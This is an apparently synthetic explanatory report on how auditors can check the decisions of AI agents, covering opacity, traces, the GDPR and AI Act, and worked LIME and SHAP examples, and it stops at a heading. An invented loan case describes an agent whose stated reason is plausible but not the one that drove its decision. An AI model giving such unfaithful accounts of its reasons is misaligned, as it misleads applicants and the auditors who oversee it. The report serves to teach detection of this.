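# Explaining the decisions of AI agents to auditors: what SHAP, LIME, confidence scores and logs can show

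## Why can nobody simply read off an agent's reasons?

An AI agent is software that takes a series of actions toward a goal and observes the result of each action before choosing the next. Many current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that continues text. Others use a network trained by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. When an agent refuses loans or approves payments, someone outside the development team has to check its decisions. This may be a financial auditor, a bank's model validator, an internal auditor, a supervisor, or an assessor who certifies products, and this report calls them all auditors. Laws and audit practice call for reasons that an auditor can test, and researchers in explainable AI try to supply them. But an agent does not store its reasons in a form that a person could look up.

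### A refused loan

In an invented case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan of 12,000 euros over four years. The bank's agent reads her application, which contains her income, employer, address and the purpose of the loan. It calls a tool to fetch her credit file, which shows two missed card payments in the past year. The agent writes a few lines of working, weighing the missed payments against her steady income, then refuses the loan. The letter to her gives the missed payments as the reason.

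If the records were kept, an auditor who arrives a month later can see the application, the bank's instructions to the agent, the call to the credit-file tool and the file it returned, the agent's written working, the decision and the letter. The whole sequence of states, actions and observations in one run is the agent's *trajectory*, and the recorded part is the *trace*. Even a complete trace lacks the computation inside the network that produced the refusal. The written working is an output of that computation, as the letter is, although it looks like a record of it.

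### How an action comes about

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model with memory, tools and a loop that feeds the result of each action back in. In the loan case, the loop runs roughly as follows. Software joins the bank's instructions and the application into one long text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers. The network multiplies and adds these numbers, layer after layer, using its parameters (also called weights), which are values fixed by training. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. The agent produces every word this way, including "refuse". When the new text has the form of a tool call, the software carries out the call and adds the credit file to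 the text.

The bank could instead use reinforcement learning to train a network that takes in the figures from an application and outputs a probability for each of three actions, say approve, refuse, or ask for another document. During training, the agent handles many simulated applications. After each one it receives a number, the reward, which could be the profit on the loan. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that actions with a high reward become more likely in similar situations. The resulting rule, which turns what the agent observes into an action, is its *policy*. (Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models, so the two kinds of agent overlap.) The parameters hold the accumulated effect of all those rewards. Nobody wrote down that a missed payment counts against an applicant, and training didn't require anyone to.

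An auditor who asks for an agent's reasons therefore faces four separate obstacles: the model's size and learned representations, the spread of the decision over many steps, random sampling combined with changing model versions, and the vendor's secrecy. Distinguishing them is useful because they call for different remedies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) builds on an older typology by Burrell, who for the same reason separated deliberate secrecy, lay people's inability to read code, and the opacity of machine learning at scale. For example, a court can order a vendor to hand over the model's weights, but the order won't make them legible.

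### Size and learned representations

An auditor who opens the model's file finds billions of decimal numbers. The same number can take part in both refusing a loan and translating a recipe.

A lender might use a small decision tree that refuses applicants whose debts exceed 40% of income, refuses any others with more than one missed payment in twelve months, and approves the rest. Anyone who reads the tree can see the reason for each decision. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks which property of a neural network prevents this. He calls a network inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. To test a suspected property, he adds it to a readable model, such as a small tree, and checks whether the model becomes unreadable.

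Neural networks are hard to read because of their size. A decision tree with millions of nested conditions is just as unreadable, because nobody can hold that many factors in mind. Even checking whether two networks compute the same thing quickly becomes difficult. By Søgaard's count, a single layer with ten parameters has over 3.5 million equivalent arrangements. Nonlinearity doesn't explain the difficulty, since small trees are also nonlinear and people read them without trouble. Søgaard argues that the lack of predefined meanings for a network's inner units doesn't explain it either, because people handle such intermediate quantities all the time. Mass, for example, is shorthand for volume times density, and a tree with a node for "mass" stays readable.

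One objection is that real networks have all these properties at once, and that the combination makes them opaque. Søgaard replies that he found no example in the literature of a model that was small and opaque, though he admits he has no proof that size is the only cause. The dispute matters less to an auditor than it might seem, because the learned quantities in a large network are mixtures of very many inputs, so size and unnamed representations occur together. Pruning still leaves too many parameters to read. Some methods remove 19 of every 20 with little loss of performance, but as Søgaard points out, a model with a million parameters would still have 50,000.

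Some information can be read directly from weights. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes a demonstration in which GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, read small networks from their raw weights alone. When the same model edited larger language models, it experimented on them, using code and repeated evaluation. Researchers also build language models to be easier to read. Gao and colleagues force most weights to zero during training so that the remaining ones form compact circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) proposes a short description of when each remaining weight should be active. If the description is right, removing the weight should lower performance on inputs where the description predicts activity and change nothing on other inputs. Researchers are still far from understanding how large language models work,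 according to the same paper.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) have come about as close as anyone to reading off a model's reasons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, as it ran. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary on the DeepLearning.AI site, describes one example. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the trace contained an internal step for "Texas" before the answer "Austin". When the researchers swapped the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

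This kind of tracing is hard to apply to the loan decision, partly because it requires access to the model. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that such methods need the model's internal states, usually from actual runs, so a file of weights is not enough without the means to run them. The tracing also misses a lot. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) lists the gaps in Anthropic's method: it does not model attention (the mechanism by which the network draws on earlier parts of the text), it leaves large parts of the computation unexplained, and it has trouble with circuits that suppress an output or stay inactive. A refusal could easily depend on a circuit that suppressed "approve". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) judges that existing methods give partial explanations of fairly simple processes, and weighing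 a credit file against an income is much more complex than recalling a state capital.

### Many steps

Even a perfect explanation of the word "refuse" could miss the reason for the refusal. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, put the difference in two formulas. A conventional model is a fixed mapping, *y* = *f*(*x*): one input, one output, and the explanation concerns that pair. An agent produces a trajectory,

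τ = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*_T),

where *s* is the agent's internal state at each step, *a* the action it takes and *o* what it observes in return. Success or failure belongs to the whole sequence.

In the loan case, suppose the agent misread the applicant's date of birth at the first step and passed the wrong date to the credit-file tool, which returned the file of a stranger with the same name. The stranger had missed two payments, while the applicant had never missed any. Given that file, every later step is sensible, because two missed payments are a fair reason for caution. An auditor who studies only the last step will find nothing wrong with the decision.

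Zhu and colleagues illustrate the general pattern with an error that occurs at step *t*, narrows the reasoning at *t* + 2, skews the choice of tool at *t* + 4 and appears as a failure at *t* + 7. An explanation of any single action does not cover the earlier steps that led to it. This is the easiest of the four obstacles to address, because the intermediate steps are text and tool calls, which a person can read if they are stored. However, Zhu and colleagues report that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of intermediate states and reasoning paths.

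### Random draws and changing versions

A language model outputs probabilities, and the software around it usually picks the next token by a weighted random draw. Suppose, to simplify, that the whole loan decision depends on one token, with probability 0.7 for "refuse" and 0.3 for "approve". The agent then refuses seven out of ten identical applications on average, and two runs on the same application disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. In a real run, the draws begin much earlier, when the agent starts writing out its reasoning, and a different opening sentence there changes the probabilities of everything after it.

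When a decision depends partly on a random draw, the answer to "why was she refused?" is that the application and the credit file made a refusal likely, and the draw then produced one. An auditor who reruns the case once therefore learns little, whether or not the result matches. Similarly, a claim about what would have changed the decision is a claim about how often it would have changed. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend checking whether a run can be reproduced when the random seed (the number from which the software generates its draws) and the tools are held fixed. That works only if somebody recorded the seed and kept the tools' answers, and if the model is still the same.

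The model an auditor examines may well not be the one that made the decision. A vendor can replace the model without changing the product name. If the old model refused a loan in March and the auditor computes an explanation on the new one in June, that explanation concerns a different function. The auditor needs a stored copy of the old weights, because retraining will not reproduce them. Søgaard points out that a network's final parameters can depend on the order of its training examples, which developers commonly do not keep.

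### The vendor's secrecy

The bank in the example probably rents access to a model built by a vendor. It sends text in and gets text back, but the vendor chooses to withhold the weights, the training data and possibly some of the model's intermediate reasoning.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that the debate has focused too much on technical opacity and too little on deliberate secrecy, and they explicitly extend the argument to agentic AI. Firms defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would give away trade secrets or let applicants game the system. These concerns can be real, but they are also convenient for a firm that wants to hide a biased or badly built system, so Cofone and Strandburg do not want courts to accept them without scrutiny. They propose starting with error rates and their distribution across groups, which a firm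 can publish without helping competitors or applicants who want to game the system. If these showed suspicious patterns, the burden would shift to the firm to justify itself and disclose more.

They also argue that technical opacity is partly a choice. The decision-maker picks the algorithm, they say, a readable one often performs nearly as well, and even with an unreadable one the firm can disclose its objectives and training data. This is a strong argument about credit scoring, since a lender could have used something like the small tree above. It is weaker for the parts of an agent's work that consist of reading free text and choosing tools, where no small readable model is available as a substitute. The disclosures would help an auditor considerably in judging whether the system as a whole deserves trust, but they wouldn't explain why this woman was refused.

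### Explanations after the fact

When people cannot read the model, they use a *post-hoc explanation*, which somebody computes or writes after the decision without changing the model. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods, give each input a number for its share in the output. The agent's letter to the applicant is also a post-hoc explanation. The alternative is a model that is readable by design, such as the small tree. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that the claim that a model is readable by design also needs proof. They give the example of attention scores inside language models, which researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether the scores reflect what drives the output.

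Jacovi and Goldberg also draw a distinction that underlies most of an auditor's work with explanations. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be entirely plausible without being faithful. In the loan example, any loan officer would accept "two missed payments" as a reason. But suppose the auditor runs the agent fifty times on the same application with a spotless credit file, and it refuses nearly every time. The auditor then restores the missed payments and changes only the address to a richer district, and the agent nearly always approves. The stated reason was plausible but false. The decision depended on the address, which the auditor could not have discovered from the wording of the letter.

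Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A judge given no explanation would at least know that the grounds were missing.

Asking people whether an explanation makes sense therefore doesn't test its faithfulness. If they could judge faithfulness, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions doesn't test it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing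 to do with how the model works.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that researchers can't see the decision process directly, so they assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. The reruns with an altered address are one such proxy. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how far an explanation holds, and for which model, task and kind of case. This question is more pressing for language models, because *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) finds that their training pushes them toward explanations that sound right.

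## What do auditors, regulators and affected people ask of an explanation?

How much an explanation has to establish depends on what its reader has to decide. The woman in the loan example must decide whether to contest the refusal, a data protection authority whether the bank broke the law, and the bank's model validator whether the agent should keep handling applications. European judges have worked out in some detail what the applicant can demand, in a dispute over a much smaller contract.

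### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month with a woman whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. The dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a person may demand to know about an automated decision.

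CK had first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court disagreed. The company had given CK a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, but the judges found that she could not understand from this how the score had been produced. Their decision was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so. The city thought the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

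CK then took the city's refusal to Vienna's administrative court. That court had to determine exactly what the company owed her, and it appointed an expert. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score's factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to CK on each factor
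- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value (an age band, for example)

The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, all calculated with the same rule, so that she could check whether the rest was accurate.

The Vienna court had good reason to want such information to be verifiable. The company had told CK that her credit standing was very good, but the profile actually used against her rated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court pointed out that if people could not verify the information, any company could supply false information and the right to receive it would be worthless. CK had reason to be suspicious because a very good rating did not fit the refusal, but she would have had much less reason to doubt a false account that was consistent with it.

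### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people in CK's position a genuine right to an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used her data to reach the result, so a merely plausible explanation is not enough. The Court also held that the company would have to explain any difference between the result it had communicated to CK and the one the real profiling produced.

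The judges reasoned from the purpose of the right. Article 22 of the GDPR entitles people to express their view on certain fully automated decisions and to contest them, and they can't do this properly without understanding the reasons. The explanation therefore has to be concise and intelligible to the person who receives it. A company can't meet that standard by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail. It also has to explain the decision even if its system is complicated.

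So the formula at the centre of the expert's list would not have counted as an explanation on its own. But the Court was deciding what an applicant needs in order to object. An official who has to check whether the company's explanation is true may still need the formula.

For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that a national court could accept a simpler explanation, in which the company told her how far different data would have led to a different result. The bank in the loan example might write, "If you had missed no card payments in the past year, we would have approved the loan." This discloses no formula and gives the applicant something to dispute or change.

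This solution is attractive, but the Court said only that a national judge could accept it, and it has limits. A true statement that the agent would have approved the applicant without the missed payments may leave out that a different address would also have reversed the decision. Applicants cannot run the agent, so they cannot tell whether the statement is true. If the agent's output varies between runs, an honest statement would also have to give frequencies, for example that the agent refused 44 of 50 times with the original file and 9 of 50 times with the missed payments removed. CK's case concerned a score, and the Court did not have to consider a system that might give a different answer the next time.

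The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can check it. The Court of Justice did not go that far or adopt the expert's list. CK can check her own data, including the credit profile that the company generated about her, under the general right of access in the same article. If the company claims that part of the information is a trade secret or contains other people's personal data, it must give that part to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much CK may see.

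Austrian law denied access as a rule whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot decide in advance how access weighs against secrecy. This is close to Cofone and Strandburg's view that a firm may claim secrecy but somebody should examine the claim. The ruling also means that the bank should find out early what its vendor will release. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, an authority can demand the information it needs from both the company responsible for the decision and any company that processes the data for that company.

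The ruling covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The loan case fits, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The law may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's briefing from summer 2026, reports that proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in the European Parliament and the Council.

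### Who owes what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as well as the data they process. Its strictest rules apply to systems it classes as *high-risk*, which include systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's trade body. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the *deployer*, who uses it professionally. A bank that buys a finished lending agent is a deployer, but one that builds its own agent around a rented language model and puts it into service under its own name seems to be both, in which case it can't send an auditor elsewhere for the provider's documents.

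| Article | Who owes it | Who benefits | What they get | Date for lending systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Deployer, authorities | A system that can log events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions that cover accuracy, limits and how to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Provider, partly through the deployer | Staff who oversee the system | The means to understand, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
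| 19 | Provider | Authorities | Retention of the logs under the provider's control | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Authorities, affected people | Monitoring of the system in use and retention of logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | Affected person | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The logging duty is less specific than an auditor might hope. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires logs to cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in operation. It sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, which includes the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for a lending agent, so a log could comply without containing the agent's written working.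 Articles 19 and 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, require logs to be kept for at least six months, so they may be gone if a borrower complains in the second year of a four-year loan.

The provider's instructions to the deployer must also contain information that an auditor can use. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, the European Commission's consolidated text, they must state the accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, the circumstances that may reduce it, and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. They must also describe the system's technical capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". A provider whose agent has no such capability could argue that this requirement doesn't apply. The provider would still have to reconcile that argument with the article's first paragraph,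 which requires it to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output.

Human overseers need something different because they work while the system is running. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* requires them to be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or reverse it. They must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A convincing but false explanation would make that harder, because a loan officer who reads "two missed payments" next to a recommended refusal has little reason to look further.

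### A right with an uncertain starting date

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a deployer's decision has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III and the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

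The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. After a fully automated refusal, the applicant would therefore presumably turn to the GDPR as the Court interpreted it in CK's case. Article 86 looks more useful when a loan officer signs a decision that the agent proposed. The applicant could then ask how much the officer relied on the agent, which an analysis of the model's inputs cannot show. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, which is also how the Court read the GDPR.

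It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the rest of the Act kept its general starting date of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a chapter that the omnibus did not postpone, so as the law is worded, it already applies.

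But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed rules. An applicant whom a bank refuses in October 2026 could argue that Annex III already exists and lists credit assessment. The bank could answer that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. A transitional provision in Article 111 seems to help the bank. If a high-risk system was in service before the postponed rules start, the Act covers its operator only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards (public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply). Taken literally, this would also exempt the bank's existing agent from Article 86, and the August 2026 date would have almost no effect. A court might avoid such an odd result. In any case, a bank that replaces the underlying language model every few months would find it hard to keep arguing that the design has not changed.

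The omnibus also gave official auditors more power. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can order operators to give it access and explanations, require them to keep data and documents, and appoint independent experts and auditors. It can fine an operator that sends it incorrect or misleading information. Similar powers could have helped the Vienna authority in CK's case.

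### American lenders and bank supervisors

In the United States, credit law has been relevant to explainable AI mainly because it requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. In May 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular about lenders that use complex algorithms. The bureau interpreted Regulation B, the federal rule against discrimination in lending, as requiring these lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, even if their model was too opaque to reveal them. In a second circular, from September 2023, the bureau added that a lender could not choose the closest reason on the official sample form if it did not accurately reflect the real one. These circulars express agency policy, which the bureau can withdraw without changing the regulation, so a lender or auditor should check that they have not been withdrawn before relying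 on them.

The two circulars centre on the same problem as CK's case. "Delinquent past credit obligations" is an acceptable reason to give on a form, but the form is wrong if the agent actually based its decision on the applicant's address.

Bank supervisors are interested in the model as a whole. From 2011, guidance known as SR 11-7 called for American banks to review each model at least once a year and have independent people validate it. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, which the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes. The new guidance covers *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether a model's design makes sense for its purpose, and *outcomes analysis*, the comparison of a model's outputs with what later happened. But the agencies excluded generative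 and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance covers a bank's old statistical scorecard, which a competent person can read in an afternoon, but not the language-model agent that replaces it. The bulletin does not define agentic AI, so banks could argue either way about whether the guidance covers a reinforcement-learning network that only chooses between approving, refusing and asking for another document.

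The exclusion matters less than it might because the guidance is not enforceable even where it applies, and because banks still have to manage the risks of the excluded systems. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from the guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the agencies expect banks to apply their general risk management and governance to these systems, and that supervisors can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. But banks no longer have a common description of what validating an agent would involve. The agencies announced in April that they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

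The new guidance is also less strict about vendor models. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's summary, the 2011 guidance required banks to obtain evidence from a vendor about how it had developed the model, validate the model independently and plan for disruptions. The agencies now accept that proprietary components may limit what a bank can see, and describe sound practice as developing an understanding of the model, monitoring it and analysing its outcomes. A bank that follows this approach may know the default rate on loans its agent approved but be unable to explain why the agent refused a particular person.

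An annex to the European AI omnibus lists "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies. The annex sets out codes for the technologies that an official product-assessment body may ask for permission to assess. The listing treats agents as something that people will examine, though it doesn't explain how to examine them.

### What a financial auditor accepts as evidence

Financial auditors have long thought about when to believe a company's records, and their criteria transfer well to AI. International Standard on Auditing 500, in the version that took effect in December 2009, calls evidence *sufficient* if there is enough of it and *appropriate* if it is relevant and reliable. More evidence may not make up for poor quality. For instance, a thousand refusal letters from the same agent do not show that its stated reasons are true, because any fault in how it writes the letters would affect them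 all.

Under the standard, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from an independent source outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, or if it exists as a document. Internal evidence is more reliable when the company has effective controls over preparing and keeping it.

An auditor can use these rules to roughly rank the evidence about the refused loan. The credit file came from an outside agency, so it is good evidence of what that agency reported. The trace is internal, and its value depends on whether anyone could have altered it afterwards. The agent's letter is weak evidence of the agent's reasons, since the system under examination wrote it. Rerunning the stored agent with one fact changed gives direct evidence, provided the stored agent is the one that decided in March. An attribution chart that the bank's developers supply is somewhere in between. The auditor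 would want to recompute it and confirm that it measures something relevant.

Different auditors need different parts of this. A financial auditor mostly cares about amounts in the accounts, so a wrongly refused loan matters less to her than a wrongly approved one, which the bank may have overvalued. She needs to know whether the agent's errors could add up to a material sum. A model validator also looks at many decisions together, and needs error rates and the conditions that make them worse. An internal auditor checks whether the bank followed its own rules, and needs to know who could override the agent, how often anyone did, and whether the logs exist. An assessor who certifies a product examines it before it has made decisions about anyone, so he has to rely on its documentation and on tests. Only the supervisor or court that handles a complaint has to establish exactly why one applicant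 was refused. It needs the case file, the version of the agent that made the decision, and the power to see what the vendor keeps secret.

### Five questions for an audit

Neither the Court's judgment nor the AI Act articles on logs, transparency, oversight and explanation prescribe SHAP, LIME or any other technique. appliedAI Institute's engineering guide to Article 13, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, treats explainability techniques as one of several practices that contribute to transparent operation. That reading is sensible, because running SHAP or LIME may help a bank comply but isn't enough on its own. If the bank sent the applicant the numbers that SHAP computes for her refusal, the Court's objection to bare formulas would apply. The numbers also don't describe the loan officer's part in the decision, which belongs in an explanation under Article 86, and a validator can't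 learn from them how many of the agent's decisions turn out badly.

The rules do all require somebody to find out the same few things. An auditor can put these as five questions about any agent.

1. **Which inputs counted?** Under the Court's judgment, the applicant must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the American bureau asked lenders for the principal reasons. In the loan case, the answer should reveal whether the address played a part as well as the missed payments.

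2. **What change would have altered the decision?** The Court accepted that an answer to this may be explanation enough for the applicant. It differs from the question about inputs, because an input can carry weight in a decision that would have gone the same way without it. If her income was also too low for the loan, a spotless credit file might not have helped her.

3. **What happened, step by step?** The Court considered a full description of the steps too long for the applicant, but an auditor who wants to find the wrong date of birth in the first tool call needs exactly that. The logging rules in Article 12 serve this purpose, as does the demand in Article 86 for an account of the system's role.

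4. **Was the stated reason the operative one?** This follows from the words "actually applied", from CK's contradictory scores and from the bureau's warning about convenient items on a form. The financial auditor's preference for evidence that she obtains herself points the same way: the agent's statement is the claim under test, so the support for it has to come from elsewhere.

5. **How likely is the decision to be wrong?** Providers must state accuracy under Article 13, overseers need to know when to override under Article 14, and American model validators compare outputs with later outcomes. An agent can give its true reason for a refusal and still be wrong about the applicant, for example because two missed payments say little about whether someone with a steady income will repay 12,000 euros.

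## How do SHAP and LIME produce their numbers, and what do these establish?

When asked which inputs affected a decision, developers often use SHAP or LIME. Both methods change the input, run the model again and record the new output, so in their general form they don't need access to the model's weights. The output must be a number.

Suppose the bank's agent gives each application a refusal score between 0 and 1, averaged over many runs if its output varies. The developers vary three facts about the applicant: whether her credit file shows missed payments, whether she uses most of her card limit, and whether she has a new address. They try all eight combinations. In this version of the case, the address never changes the score, so the effect of these facts can be fully described by four scores, one for each combination of the other two.

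| | Low card use | High card use |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Missed payments | 0.30 | 0.80 |

All three facts are true of the applicant, so she scores 0.80. Missed payments alone add 0.20 to the lowest score, and high card use alone adds 0.10. Together they add 0.70, so the other 0.40 comes from the combination. A method that gives each fact a single number has to allocate that 0.40 somehow, and SHAP and LIME use different rules to do so.

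### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near any one case (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016).

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. The applicant becomes (1, 1, 1).
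2. Make altered copies by switching off a random selection of parts.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using only a few of the parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and his co-authors write the whole procedure as one objective:

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, π_x) + Ω(*g*) ]

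Here *x* is the case, *f* is the black box, and *G* is the set of simple models that could serve as explanations. The term *L* measures how badly a candidate *g* imitates *f* near *x*, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. "Argmin" means that LIME picks the candidate with the lowest total. For the linear version, the first term is

*L* = Σ π_x(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², with π_x(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).

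For each altered copy, *z* is the form the black box receives, and *z*′ is the same copy written as zeros and ones. The squared bracket is the simple model's error on that copy. *D* is the copy's distance from the original, and the width σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The penalty Ω limits *g* to *K* parts, because it is infinite if *g* uses more and zero otherwise. Finding the exact optimum under this limit would take too long, so LIME first selects *K* parts with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

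With only three facts, the developers can use all eight copies once and skip the random sampling. Let *D*² be the number of facts switched off, and choose σ so that each switched-off fact halves a copy's weight. The best-fitting linear model is then

*g* = −0.08 + 0.47 × (missed payments) + 0.37 × (high card use) + 0 × (new address).

For the applicant herself, this gives 0.76 rather than the agent's 0.80, because no model of this form can match all four scores. The coefficients also depend on σ. If σ is very large, all copies count nearly equally and the coefficients fall to 0.40 and 0.30. If it is very small, the copies with one fact removed dominate and the coefficients rise to 0.60 and 0.50. Each pair is a correct LIME explanation of the same score, so an auditor also needs the settings used to produce it.

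Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the inputs that a model uses. They trained readable classifiers on book and DVD reviews and restricted them to at most ten words per review. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence for small models of that kind, but the test can't be repeated directly on a large network, because nobody has a list of the inputs the network uses.

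They also describe two limits. First, the list of parts may be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, if a model calls sepia photographs "retro", no selection of image patches will explain that. Second, if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no linear model that imitates it well. An auditor can detect the second problem by asking for a measure of how well the fitted model matches the black box on the altered copies. Ribeiro and his co-authors suggest presenting this measure with the explanation.

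### SHAP: dividing the score by fixed rules

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed their rule for sharing out a score from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find what one employee deserves, compare the profit with and without her for every possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average of the differences. The result is her Shapley value. SHAP puts the inputs in the place of the employees and the model's output in the place of the profit:

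φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*N*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*N*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of facts that leaves out fact *i*. *N* is the set of all facts, |*S*| is the number of facts in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the facts in *S* are present. The second bracket is what fact *i* adds to the group's output. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the facts in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

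The loan case is easier to compute directly from the orders. The address adds nothing wherever it comes and doesn't affect what the other two facts add, so only the order of those two matters.

| Order | Added by missed payments | Added by high card use |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| High card use first | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
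| Average | **0.40** | **0.30** |

The Shapley values are 0.40 for the missed payments, 0.30 for high card use and 0 for the address. They add up to 0.70, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.80 and the starting score of 0.10. The values for missed payments and high card use each consist of what that fact adds alone plus half of the 0.40 that comes from their combination.

A simpler method is to remove one fact at a time from the full application. This gives 0.60 and 0.50, which add up to 1.10, more than there is to divide, because the method counts the contribution of the combination twice. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives the extreme case of two inputs that produce an output of 1 only together. Removing either one loses the whole output, so each gets 1. These numbers divide the output poorly, but unlike Shapley values, they correctly describe what happens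 when one input is removed.

### What "absent" means

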